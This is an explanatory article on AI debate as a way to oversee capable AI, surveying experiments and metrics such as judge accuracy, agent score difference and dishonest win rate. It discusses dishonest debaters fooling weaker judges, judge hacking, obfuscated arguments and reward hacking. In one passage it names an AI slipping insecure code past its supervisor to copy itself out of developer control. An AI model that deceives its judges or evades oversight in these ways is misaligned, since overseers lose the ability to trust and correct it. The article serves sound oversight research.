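# Metrics for judging whether AI debate protocols resist persuasive falsehood

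## What a debate experiment measures

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for their supervisors to check. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. The hope is that truth will beat persuasive falsehood even when the judge could not have found the truth alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI that keep working as the AI becomes more capable than its supervisors.

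Experimenters change the rules of a debate, for example by adding a rebuttal round, capping the length of arguments or requiring quotations from a source, and then report whether the change helped. "Helped" can mean several things, and a change that helps in one sense may do nothing, or do harm, in another. Telling these senses apart requires knowing what happens in a debate and what an experimenter can record about it.

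### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues started from the limits of human feedback. People can teach a machine by demonstration if they can do the task themselves. If they can't, they may still recognise a good result, as most people would recognise a robot's backflip. Some tasks are too hard for people either to demonstrate or to judge, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to find. A second AI could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply. Debate lets two AIs continue this exchange until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

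The basic game is zero-sum. Both agents receive a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The agents have followed the single line of argument on which each thought its case was strongest, without listing every consideration for and against the two places.

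The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below some enormous number, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. Because the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names a false half, Alice divides it again, and they continue until the dispute concerns a single number that the judge can test. For a range of 2<sup>100</sup> numbers, this takes about a hundred divisions. Irving and colleagues showed more generally that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computation could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time.

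Ordinary disputes do not divide as neatly, but something similar can happen. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes an informal game in which two people see a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat and points to the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that it shows a dog, says the green patch is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the patch. Bob has to defend each lie with another, and the honest player tended to win, but these were casual games among colleagues.

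The 2018 proposal uses debate to train agents. They would debate copies of themselves, much as Go programs learn by playing against themselves, and learn from the judge's verdicts. If lying loses debates, training should make the agents honest. After training, an agent could answer a user's question without a debate.

All of this depends on the judge, because the game rewards an agent for convincing the judge, which is not the same as being right. Irving and colleagues conceded that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. People may refuse to give up a false belief they already held, or lose track of a long argument. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early outside discussion, raised the question of whether humans can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the obfuscated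 arguments problem, which would remain even with a perfectly attentive judge. A debater can sometimes easily produce a dishonest argument that its opponent cannot efficiently refute. In the prime-counting game, this would be like Bob knowing that the total is wrong but having no practical way to tell which half to attack. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) treats judge hacking as a central danger for this kind of oversight.

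### A standard experiment

In a debate experiment, the judge must be unable to answer the question unaided, but the experimenter must know the correct answer, or ground truth, to score the verdict. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, met this requirement by hiding a text from the judge. Their models are now several generations old, but later experimenters have borrowed much of the design.

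The questions came from QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of long passages, with questions by writers who had read the whole text. Khan and colleagues used only science-fiction stories. They kept only hard questions with clear answers, meaning those that every reader with unlimited time, but fewer than half of those given 45 seconds with the story, had answered correctly. Each question had four possible answers, and the experimenters kept the correct one and the wrong one that readers had rated most tempting.

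Fiction suits the purpose because general knowledge doesn't help judges much. This experiment's design was modelled on *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which human judges estimated the probability of each answer before the debate began. In 91% of debates, the judge gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

In each debate, two language models read the story, and each received one of the two answers to defend. Their instructions were nearly identical, and neither prompt revealed which answer was false. The debaters wrote their arguments at the same time in each of three rounds, so they could see only the arguments from earlier rounds. Before writing, each could reason in a scratchpad hidden from everyone else. The judge, a language model in some experiments and a person in others, saw the question, the two answers and the finished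 transcript, then chose an answer.

Debaters could quote the story. A simple program removed punctuation and capital letters, searched the text for the quoted words, and marked each quotation as verified or unverified. The judge had instructions to trust only the verified ones. Khan and colleagues point out that without such a check, the dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct. The check establishes only that the words occur in the story, so a debater can still quote them misleadingly or leave out the next sentence.

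Two further rules dealt with weaknesses of language-model judges. These judges tend to favour longer arguments, so the experimenters limited each argument to 150 words, for a maximum of 900 across two debaters and three rounds. They also tend to favour an answer because of its position on the page, so the experimenters submitted every transcript twice, swapping the debaters' positions the second time. A judge that always picks the first answer is then right once and wrong once, which is no better than guessing.

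Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to make debaters more persuasive without training them. The debater writes N arguments, and another model, which like the judge has not seen the story, picks the one most likely to win. In one debate about a narrator's opinion of a character named Ildwar Gorb, two arguments for the same answer received winning probabilities of about 99.98% and 95.4%, so the first was the better candidate. The selection ignores the ground truth, so it favours persuasive arguments whether the debater is defending the right answer or the wrong one.

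### Who argues, and for what

Experimenters also need a baseline to compare debate with. They usually use consultancy, introduced by Michael and colleagues, in which an AI consultant argues for one answer and the judge can question it but hears from no opponent. Consultancy imitates a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its output, in which the raters cannot tell true from false and the model learns to sound right. Khan and colleagues ran each consultancy twice, once for each answer, and averaged the results. They also allowed the consultant 300 words per argument, so that the judge could read up to 900 words of expert argument under either protocol.

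In these experiments the experimenter assigns each debater an answer to defend, and one debater must always defend a false one. In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues nonetheless assigned a liar in their first experiment, reasoning that if an honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the strategy that training would find. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studied both assigned roles and open debate, in which one debater defends whichever answer it would have given if asked directly and its opponent defends the other. Open debate is closer to how people would use a trained system, but it yields fewer errors to study, since the model's own choice was correct on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task.

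Self-play is a debate between two copies of one model, and cross-play is a debate between different models. Self-play measures how well the judge copes when truth and falsehood have equally skilled advocates. It cannot show which of two models is the better debater, because the same model wins and loses every time. Khan and colleagues therefore held a cross-play tournament to compare models, using a separate set of questions.

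The template remains in use with newer models. Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate for three turns each, with assigned sides, swapped order and a consultancy baseline. They hid no text from the judges, so the debaters' advantage had to come from greater ability or knowledge. The judges included 507 members of the public, who judged unfamiliar topics in science and technology. This change matters because hiding a story only approximates the situation that worries people. It gives the judge less information than the debaters, whereas the judge of a very advanced AI may have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

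### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose an experimenter reports that verified quotations help. The sentence could express any of four claims:

1. Judges reach more accurate verdicts with the debaters available today.
2. A debater earns more by defending the truth than by defending a falsehood.
3. The benefit lasts as debaters become more persuasive.
4. AI systems trained on the verdicts give better answers.

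A judge can reach accurate verdicts under a protocol that gives the AI no incentive to tell the truth. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) illustrate this in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* with an imaginary protocol in which an AI picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would therefore have been right more than 90% of the time, but the protocol would have provided no oversight, because it would have rewarded false answers as much as true ones.

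A benefit measured today may also not last. Developers train most language models to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that such models sometimes concede when they have to defend a wrong answer, which makes the judge's job trivial. Any rule that led to more concessions would raise the judge's accuracy, but the gain would disappear once debaters learned to stop conceding. The benefit of a rule that exposes bad arguments might last much longer, but one experiment with one set of debaters cannot distinguish between the two kinds of rule.

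Training raises a different issue, since its product is the trained model and the verdicts are only a means to it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play both a proposer that solves a mathematics problem and a critic that attacks the solution. The reward came from the votes of a weaker judge that they never updated. The goal of such a system is correct solutions, which can improve while the judging gets worse. Kenton and colleagues cite a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the proposer's answers became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Accurate judging can also do little to improve the solutions, because verdicts on problems that the proposer already solves will teach it very little.

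So each of the four claims needs its own measure, and evidence for one is at best indirect evidence for the others.

### The effect of a protocol feature

A protocol feature is one rule of the debate that an experimenter can switch on or off. Its effect is a difference between two results:

effect of the feature = M(debate with the feature) − M(debate without it)

M stands for whichever measure suits the claim. The questions, the debaters, the judge and all the other rules must be the same in both terms. Comparing debate with consultancy does not isolate any single feature, because consultancy removes the opponent and usually also lets the judge ask questions. Khan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of quotations by running the same protocol with arguments only, with quotations only, and with both.

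An experimenter sometimes can't change one feature of a debate while holding everything else fixed. For example, a debate of two rounds at 150 words per argument has 600 words in all. Adding a third round either raises the total to 900 words, which gives the judge more to read, or lowers the limit to 100 words per argument. The experimenter has to choose one and report it, since a judge's preference for long arguments could look like a benefit of the extra round.

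In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing six of its pixels, one at a time, to a judge that saw nothing else. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit in advance and 74.4% when the liar could wait, which puts the effect of early commitment at 14.5 percentage points. The judging rule also seems to have changed, from a choice between two named digits to a choice among all ten, but this does not affect the comparison, because a liar free to wait would name whichever wrong digit the judge found most likely. The committed liar got nine attempts per image, one for each wrong digit, and needed only one success. This smaller difference did affect the comparison, because random noise in the programs' play helped the committed liar. The experimenters reduced the noise by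 averaging three runs of each attempt. Without the averaging, the honest player won 87.7% of games, and the effect shrinks to 13.3 points.

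## Judge accuracy and what it is compared with

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. Most experimenters report it, but an accuracy of 76% means little unless we know whether the same judge would have reached, say, 50% or 80% without the debate. Much of the disagreement over whether debate works is about this baseline.

### Calculating accuracy

For debate, the calculation is a simple proportion:

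judge accuracy in debate = verdicts for the correct answer / all verdicts

Khan and colleagues calculate judge accuracy from self-play debates. The judge reads each transcript in both orders, so 100 debates yield 200 verdicts. If 152 of these are right, the accuracy is 76%.

Consultancy takes two runs per question, because the result depends heavily on which answer the consultant has to defend:

judge accuracy in consultancy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant defends the correct answer + accuracy when the consultant defends the wrong answer)

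Suppose a judge sides with the consultant on 90 questions out of 100 when the consultant is right, and on 70 out of 100 when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is 90% in the first set of runs and 30% in the second, which averages to 60%. A judge who believes everything scores 100% and 0%, for an average of 50%, and so does a judge who tosses a coin. The same formula can be written another way:

judge accuracy in consultancy = 50% + ½ × (how often the judge believes a correct consultant − how often the judge believes a wrong one)

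In the example, this gives 50% + ½ × (90% − 70%) = 60%. Accuracy in this kind of consultancy therefore depends only on how much more often the judge believes the truth than the falsehood, so being trusting or suspicious in general does not raise it.

### Results with a hidden story

Khan and colleagues compared a judge's accuracy in debate with its accuracy in consultancy and its accuracy when it saw only the question and the two answers. As an upper limit, they used the accuracy of a judge who could read the whole story.

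| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | about 89% or more |

Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so the model judge did no better than chance before the debate. Consultancy raised its accuracy only to 54%. By the second formula above, this means that the model chose the consultant's answer only 8 percentage points more often when the consultant was truthful than when it was lying. For the human judges, the difference was 56 points. These figures come from 47 questions, but debate also led to higher accuracy than consultancy when model judges answered a larger set of 400.

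The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In consultancies, people most often reached the wrong verdict because they failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the other side has an incentive to supply those quotations without being asked. Judges in debates most often erred because the honest debater made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations.

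Judges could ask questions in a consultancy, which might have confounded the comparison with debate, so Khan and colleagues also ran debates in which human judges could question the debaters after each round. Judges were equally accurate in debates with and without questions, so being able to ask questions does not seem to matter much here.

To put these results on one scale, Khan and colleagues also calculated how much of the distance between an unaided judge and a fully informed judge each protocol covers:

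performance gap recovered = (accuracy under the protocol − accuracy unaided) / (accuracy with the full text − accuracy unaided)

For the model judge in the table, debate recovers 62% of the gap, calculated as (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), and consultancy recovers about 13%. On the larger set of questions, debate recovered 60%.

The share of the gap that debate recovered depends heavily on the upper limit. Khan and colleagues used the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues had measured for readers of the same dataset, rather than testing human judges with the full story themselves. They expected the true figure to be higher because they had kept only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly. For human judges, debate recovered 97% of the gap if the limit is 89%, but 70% if it is 100%.

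### Nine tasks instead of one

All of these results come from one kind of question, in which the judge lacks a text that the debaters have. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds more widely. Four language models judged debates on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each task. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, then a leading Google model. They argued for three rounds, choosing the most persuasive of four drafts each time.

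In three of the tasks, a source text was hidden from the judge, as in the study by Khan and colleagues. In five others, which included school mathematics, logic puzzles, general knowledge and graduate-level science, the judge and the debaters had the same information, and the debaters' only advantage was greater ability. The ninth task combined questions with images that everyone could see. The science questions appeared in two forms. In one, the debaters could quote an expert's explanation that the judge could not read, which allowed a direct comparison between a gap in information and a gap in ability.

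Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. Against a judge answering alone, the results depended on the task and on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, source text hidden | Debate compared with no help, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest judge | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
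| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could handle, debate made no clear difference to accuracy compared with no help. On the tasks with a source text, every judge was most accurate when it could read the text itself. Even a weak model did better this way than by reading the arguments of two stronger models.

Kenton and colleagues considered the two middle rows the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates. This fits Irving and Askell's (2019) idea that debate can only amplify a judge's abilities once the judge has enough ability to begin with, as recounted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research agenda. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it had no stronger model to learn from. The DeepMind agenda summarises the experiment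 as showing no significant advantage for debate over asking the weak judge directly when no information is hidden from it. This summary omits the small gain for GPT-3.5 but describes the overall result fairly.

One possible explanation is that developers train language models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates, so a model might judge badly even when the arguments are good. Some evidence for this comes from 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error of its own. The honest debater often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge failed to use the objection. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In half of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it in a way that suited its answer.

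Judge accuracy measures the combined effect of the debate, the judge and the questions. It can be low even if the protocol produced the argument that a more careful judge would have needed to answer correctly.

The debaters must also know something that the judge does not. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked whether a critic helps a judge check a given answer in areas where the correct answer can be verified. According to Carro and colleagues, they found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Debate made no difference on code and logic tasks where the critic had no such advantage. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also examine where debate stops helping, in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

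### Why both baselines are weak

When the debaters can read a text that is hidden from the judge, a judge with no help is a weak baseline. The debate gives the judge accurate quotations from a story that the unaided judge has never seen, and almost any way of delivering them would raise the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiment with science-fiction stories, judges did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. A large improvement over the unaided judge could therefore mean only that the debate worked as a search tool. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that the problem also arises without a hidden text, because a debate between strong models always gives the judge some of their knowledge or intelligence, and there is no obvious way to subtract it.

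Consultancy solves part of this problem, because the consultant has read the story too. But in the usual version, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call random consultancy, the consultant argues for the wrong answer exactly half the time. Kenton and colleagues themselves called it a weak baseline for this reason. The finding that debate beats it is useful but unsurprising, because it is close to finding that judges do better when they always hear both sides than when they half the time hear only the wrong one.

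A fairer test of argument would give the judge a case for each answer, written by advocates who never reply to each other. Debates with one simultaneous round do this, since neither debater sees the other's argument before writing. When Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one, accuracy did not change significantly. Khan and colleagues' model judges were also most accurate after one or two rounds. In these experiments, most of debate's advantage over consultancy seems to come from the judge hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal.

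The even split between right and wrong answers also differs from ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy has the same structure as a common situation, in which a person questions one AI model and decides whether to accept its answer. The model in that situation is usually right much more than half the time. If *e* is the share of questions on which the consultant is wrong, the judge's accuracy becomes:

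judge accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy with a correct consultant + *e* × accuracy with a wrong consultant

A judge might be right 95% of the time when the consultant is correct and 20% of the time when the consultant is wrong. In random consultancy, *e* is 50% and the judge's accuracy is 57.5%. If the consultant is wrong on only 12% of questions, and these are no harder to judge than the rest, the same judge's accuracy is 86%. A debate protocol with 76% accuracy would beat consultancy by 18.5 points in the first case and lose to it by 10 points in the second, even though the judge and the consultant's persuasiveness are the same in both and the judge still misses four out of five wrong answers.

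A judge who accepted everything this second consultant told them would score 88%, which is higher than the 86% scored by the judge who tried to evaluate what it said. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that experimenters should check whether an oversight protocol does better than deferring to the model. They describe a related strategy in which people answer the questions they know and leave the others to the AI. If either strategy is more accurate than a protocol, users would get more correct answers without the protocol. But deference is useless as oversight because it never catches the model's errors, and a less accurate protocol may still catch some.

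Some researchers have tried to fix the problems with accuracy by scoring judges differently. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a judge who always agrees with the consultant and has an accuracy of 60.8%, but a macro-F1 of only 0.378 out of 1. F1 combines the proportion of answers labelled correct that really are correct with the proportion of correct answers that the judge finds. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for incorrect answers. The agreeable judge never finds an incorrect answer, so the second score is zero.

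A commenter on the post objected that F1 scores can change even when a judge is only guessing. If half of the answers are correct, a judge who randomly labels 50% of them correct has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one who randomly labels 90% of them correct has a macro-F1 of about 0.40, although both have an accuracy of 50%. Reporting two accuracies is simpler, one for cases where the AI defends the truth and one for cases where it doesn't. The reader can then work out the result for any rate of AI error.

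### The judge's own earlier answer

Another baseline is what the judges say they believe before the debate begins. This is of little use for the story questions, because nobody has an opinion about a story they have not read. Michael and colleagues listed their judges' lack of strong initial views as a limitation of their study, since debate might work differently on people who already have the wrong idea.

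Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19. Their judges came from two groups with different beliefs about COVID-19, and gave an opinion before and after each session. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. Debate's final accuracy was 10.1 percentage points higher, but its judges had started 1.8 points ahead, so its advantage in terms of change was 8.3 points.

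Carro and colleagues used a similar design for their unfamiliar scientific topics. On each topic, about half the judges began with a true general belief and half with a false one, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft have never existed. Each judge chose between two more specific statements, for example that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for these aircraft or that it only supported exploratory research. The judge then read a debate between the two statements and chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so nothing learned in one could affect another.

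Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while in the consultancy group it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. These results favour debate, but the groups' different starting points make the size of its advantage uncertain. The debate group began well below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. If the debates had only made people doubt what they believed and guess instead, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. The consultancy group started slightly above 50%, so it could not have gained anything in this way. The real advantage of debate could lie anywhere between 8.9 points, the gap between the two groups' final accuracies, and 18.8 points, the gap between their changes.

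Language models gave mixed results in the same experiment. When Carro and colleagues did not instruct them to hold any particular belief, their accuracy changed as follows:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
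| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Most of these models already had the facts, so a debate could add little. This may be why the results differ from those of Khan and colleagues, whose model judges had no access to the story. The loss for Gemma is harder to dismiss, because this small model changed many correct answers to wrong ones after reading an exchange between two much more capable models, and its final accuracy was no better than chance.

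In other runs, Carro and colleagues told the judge models to adopt a true or a false general belief, so that their accuracy would start near 50%, as people's did. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.25% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed, from 52.27% to 50.75%. Among the Claude judges, accuracy rose from 91.41% to 93.43% for those assigned a true belief and fell from 13.13% to 8.08% for those assigned a false one, so both groups' answers moved closer to their assigned belief. Consultancy had the opposite effect, with accuracy falling from 92% to 75% in the first group and rising from 11% to 21% in the second. The two protocols had similar overall accuracy, so overall accuracy doesn't show this difference.

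These models may not have believed anything in the way a person does. They had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may not have been persuaded by the arguments, or it may have given more weight to the first instruction.

Asking judges for an answer before the debate controls for differences in their knowledge, because each judge's final answer is compared with their own earlier one. But judges have heard no arguments when they give the first answer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of debate from the effect of receiving information. Separating the two requires a second group that gets comparable information in another form. Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both used consultancy for this, with the weakness already described.

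### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that the search for a better baseline starts from the wrong measure. Researchers want oversight that makes honesty the best policy for an AI, and in their view an experiment should measure this directly. They propose the agent score difference, which compares the reward an AI would receive for arguing for the true answer with its reward for arguing for the false one:

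agent score difference = log *p*<sub>true</sub> − log *p*<sub>false</sub>

Here *p*<sub>true</sub> is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the AI has argued for it. In a separate run, the AI argues for the false answer, and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability that the judge then gives to that answer. Because the runs are separate, the two probabilities need not add up to 1. If *p*<sub>true</sub> is 0.8 and *p*<sub>false</sub> is 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A positive difference means that the AI does better by telling the truth, a negative one means that it does better by lying, and zero means that it does equally well either way.

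In the imaginary protocol that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call OpenTrust, the judge believes whatever answer the AI picks. Its accuracy is above 90%, but its agent score difference is correctly log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the judge would have given a probability of 1 to any answer the AI picked.

The same work shows what could happen to accuracy if the AI began to respond to its rewards. One of its formulas estimates the share of cases in which the AI would argue for the truth:

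share of truthful arguments = *e*<sup>ASD/β</sup> / (1 + *e*<sup>ASD/β</sup>)

ASD is the agent score difference, *e* is the base of natural logarithms, and β describes how loosely the AI follows its incentives. The AI always picks the higher-scoring answer when β is close to zero, and picks at random when β is very large. For a difference of 0.29 and a β of 1, it argues for the truth about 57% of the time. Under OpenTrust the formula gives 50% for any β above zero, so the judge's accuracy would drop from over 90% to 50%.

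In a simultaneous debate between two copies of one model, the new measure and the old one largely coincide. One copy argues for the truth and the other for the falsehood in a single transcript, so it makes no difference which of them one calls "the AI". The judge reads that transcript once and divides a probability of 1 between the two answers. This means that *p*<sub>false</sub> = 1 − *p*<sub>true</sub>, and the formula becomes:

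agent score difference in simultaneous self-play = log (*p*<sub>true</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>true</sub>))

The log-odds that the judge gives the correct answer are zero when the judge is undecided and rise as the judge becomes more confident of the truth, reaching about 1.39 at a probability of 0.8. They add only the judge's degree of confidence to plain accuracy. A judge who moves from 0.6 to 0.9 on the correct answer gives the same verdict, but the log-odds increase. When debaters speak in turn, the equation no longer holds exactly, because the second speaker can answer the first, and the transcript depends on which side speaks second.

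Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers were wrong to compare debate with consultancy on accuracy, since the two measures are not equivalent in consultancy. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the score used in their experiment ranks random consultancy and simultaneous debate in the same order as the average probability that the judge gives to the truth. Logarithms become infinite when a judge gives an answer a probability of zero, so they replaced the logarithm with a Brier score, which is based on squared errors. The version they print simplifies to 2 × (*p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>). This is the same comparison as in the second formula for consultancy accuracy, with probabilities in place of verdicts. In both protocols, it equals four times the average probability given to the truth, minus two.

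With logarithms, the order can differ. The judge who believes a truthful consultant with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6 gives the truth an average probability of 0.6 over the two runs. A debate judge who gives the truth a probability of 0.6 has the same average, but the agent score difference is 0.41 in the debate and 0.29 in the consultancy.

The proposal has a greater effect on what the baselines mean. If the aim is accurate verdicts with today's AI, comparing debate with a consultant that is wrong half the time makes little sense. If the aim is to reward honesty, an experimenter must make the consultant lie to find out how much reward a lie would get. The unaided judge also becomes a more sensible comparison. An AI rewarded for agreeing with the judge's existing view has some incentive to be truthful, provided that the judge is usually right, and a protocol should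 improve on that incentive. However, an improvement could still come entirely from the information in a debate rather than from the arguing.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran an experiment on 100 school mathematics problems, with a small model, GPT-4o mini, as the only judge. It judged versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, some of which had a calculator. On the scale from −2 to 2, the four types of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and the judge alone scored 1.24. A protocol in which the judge read a single argument and asked no questions scored 1.23. The four types of consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37.

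Converted to probabilities, these numbers show that the judge alone gave the true answer an average probability of about 81%, while debate raised this to 84–86% and consultancy lowered it to 57–59%. Debate's lead over consultancy is therefore several times larger than its lead over the judge alone, and most of it comes from consultancy making the judge worse.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to manipulate it, since a single argument without questions did far less damage. But the two AIs also had different instructions, which might account for some of the gap. The consultant was told that neither its answer nor its arguments had to be correct, and that its sole goal was to convince the judge. The AI that wrote a single argument also had to defend its answer regardless of the truth, but it was told to give a plausible interpretation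 of the question that would make the answer right.

The liars in this experiment, as in the earlier ones, were ordinary language models instructed to defend a false answer. Their rewards represent those of a deceptive AI only if such models can imitate one reasonably well. The measure also requires questions with known answers, and a protocol could do well on those but not on the questions people would need it for.

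An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If the score difference in favor of honesty is 1.4 on 99 questions and −2 on the hundredth, where the judge is completely fooled, the average is still 1.37, about the same as the lowest debate score in the experiment. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend that future work also look at the worst scores. Their example is an AI that gets one piece of insecure code past its supervisor and uses it to copy itself out of the developer's control.

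## How often the false side wins

The dishonest win rate is the share of debates that the side defending the false answer wins. It sounds like a more direct measure of danger than accuracy, but in the standard experiment the two are the same measurement. Every debate has one true side and one false side, and the judge has to pick one of them. Whenever the judge is wrong, the false side has won:

dishonest win rate = 1 − judge accuracy

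The human judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues reached the right verdict in 88% of debates, so the false side won the other 12%. Because the second figure follows from the first, reporting both adds no information.

Reporting the false side's win rate instead of the judge's accuracy affects how a result looks. If accuracy falls from 98% to 91%, the judge seems a little worse, but the same change means the false side went from winning 2% of debates to winning 9%.

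An experiment posted on the forum LessWrong used the dishonest win rate as its main measure. Its author had a language model invent three fictional worlds, each with a page-long description, and write 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, read the description and debated each question for three rounds. The judge could not read the description, but it could put a limited number of claims to an "oracle". This was another copy of Llama that had the description and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". With three debates per question, there were 318 debates in all. The false side won this often:

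| Claims the judge could check | Llama 3.3 70B judging | Llama 3 8B judging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges did worse when they could check one or two facts than when they could check none. The false side never won when the judge could make 20 checks, but the author tested this only with the larger judge, on 39 debates.

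The author read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without the oracle but incorrectly with it. For the larger judge, about 60% of these errors began when the oracle rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no". The smaller judge usually went wrong by checking a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusting that debater's conclusion. A better oracle would prevent many errors of the first kind, but the second kind could happen even with a perfect one.

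The 1.9% is less impressive than it looks, because the author gives no result for a judge who saw the questions without a debate. The dishonest debaters may also have been weak. In the one debate the author printed, the dishonest debater admitted the main fact against it and argued only that the fact was misleading.

### Unequal debaters

The equation above holds for any set of debates with one true and one false side, even if the debaters are different models. But in cross-play, each debater also has its own dishonest win rate, which accuracy does not measure.

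Suppose a strong model and a weak model debate 200 questions, and each defends the truth on 100 of them. The strong model wins 95 debates when it defends the truth and 40 when it defends a falsehood. The judge is right in 95 + 60 = 155 debates, so accuracy is 77.5% and the overall dishonest win rate is 22.5%. That rate averages the strong model's 40% success rate when defending a falsehood with the weak model's 5%. The 40% is the more relevant figure for assessing whether a capable AI could deceive its judge.

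A debater's dishonest win rate depends on its opponent, so it means little unless we know whom it debated. A strong liar, for example, would probably win less often against an honest copy of itself.

### When the AI chooses its answer

With open roles, the judge must notice when the AI has chosen a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues studied this in their 2024 experiments by reusing their existing debates and consultancies. They treated the copy defending the model's own answer in each debate as the "protagonist", and kept only the consultancies in which the consultant had defended that answer.

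The model's own choice was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden source text, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images.

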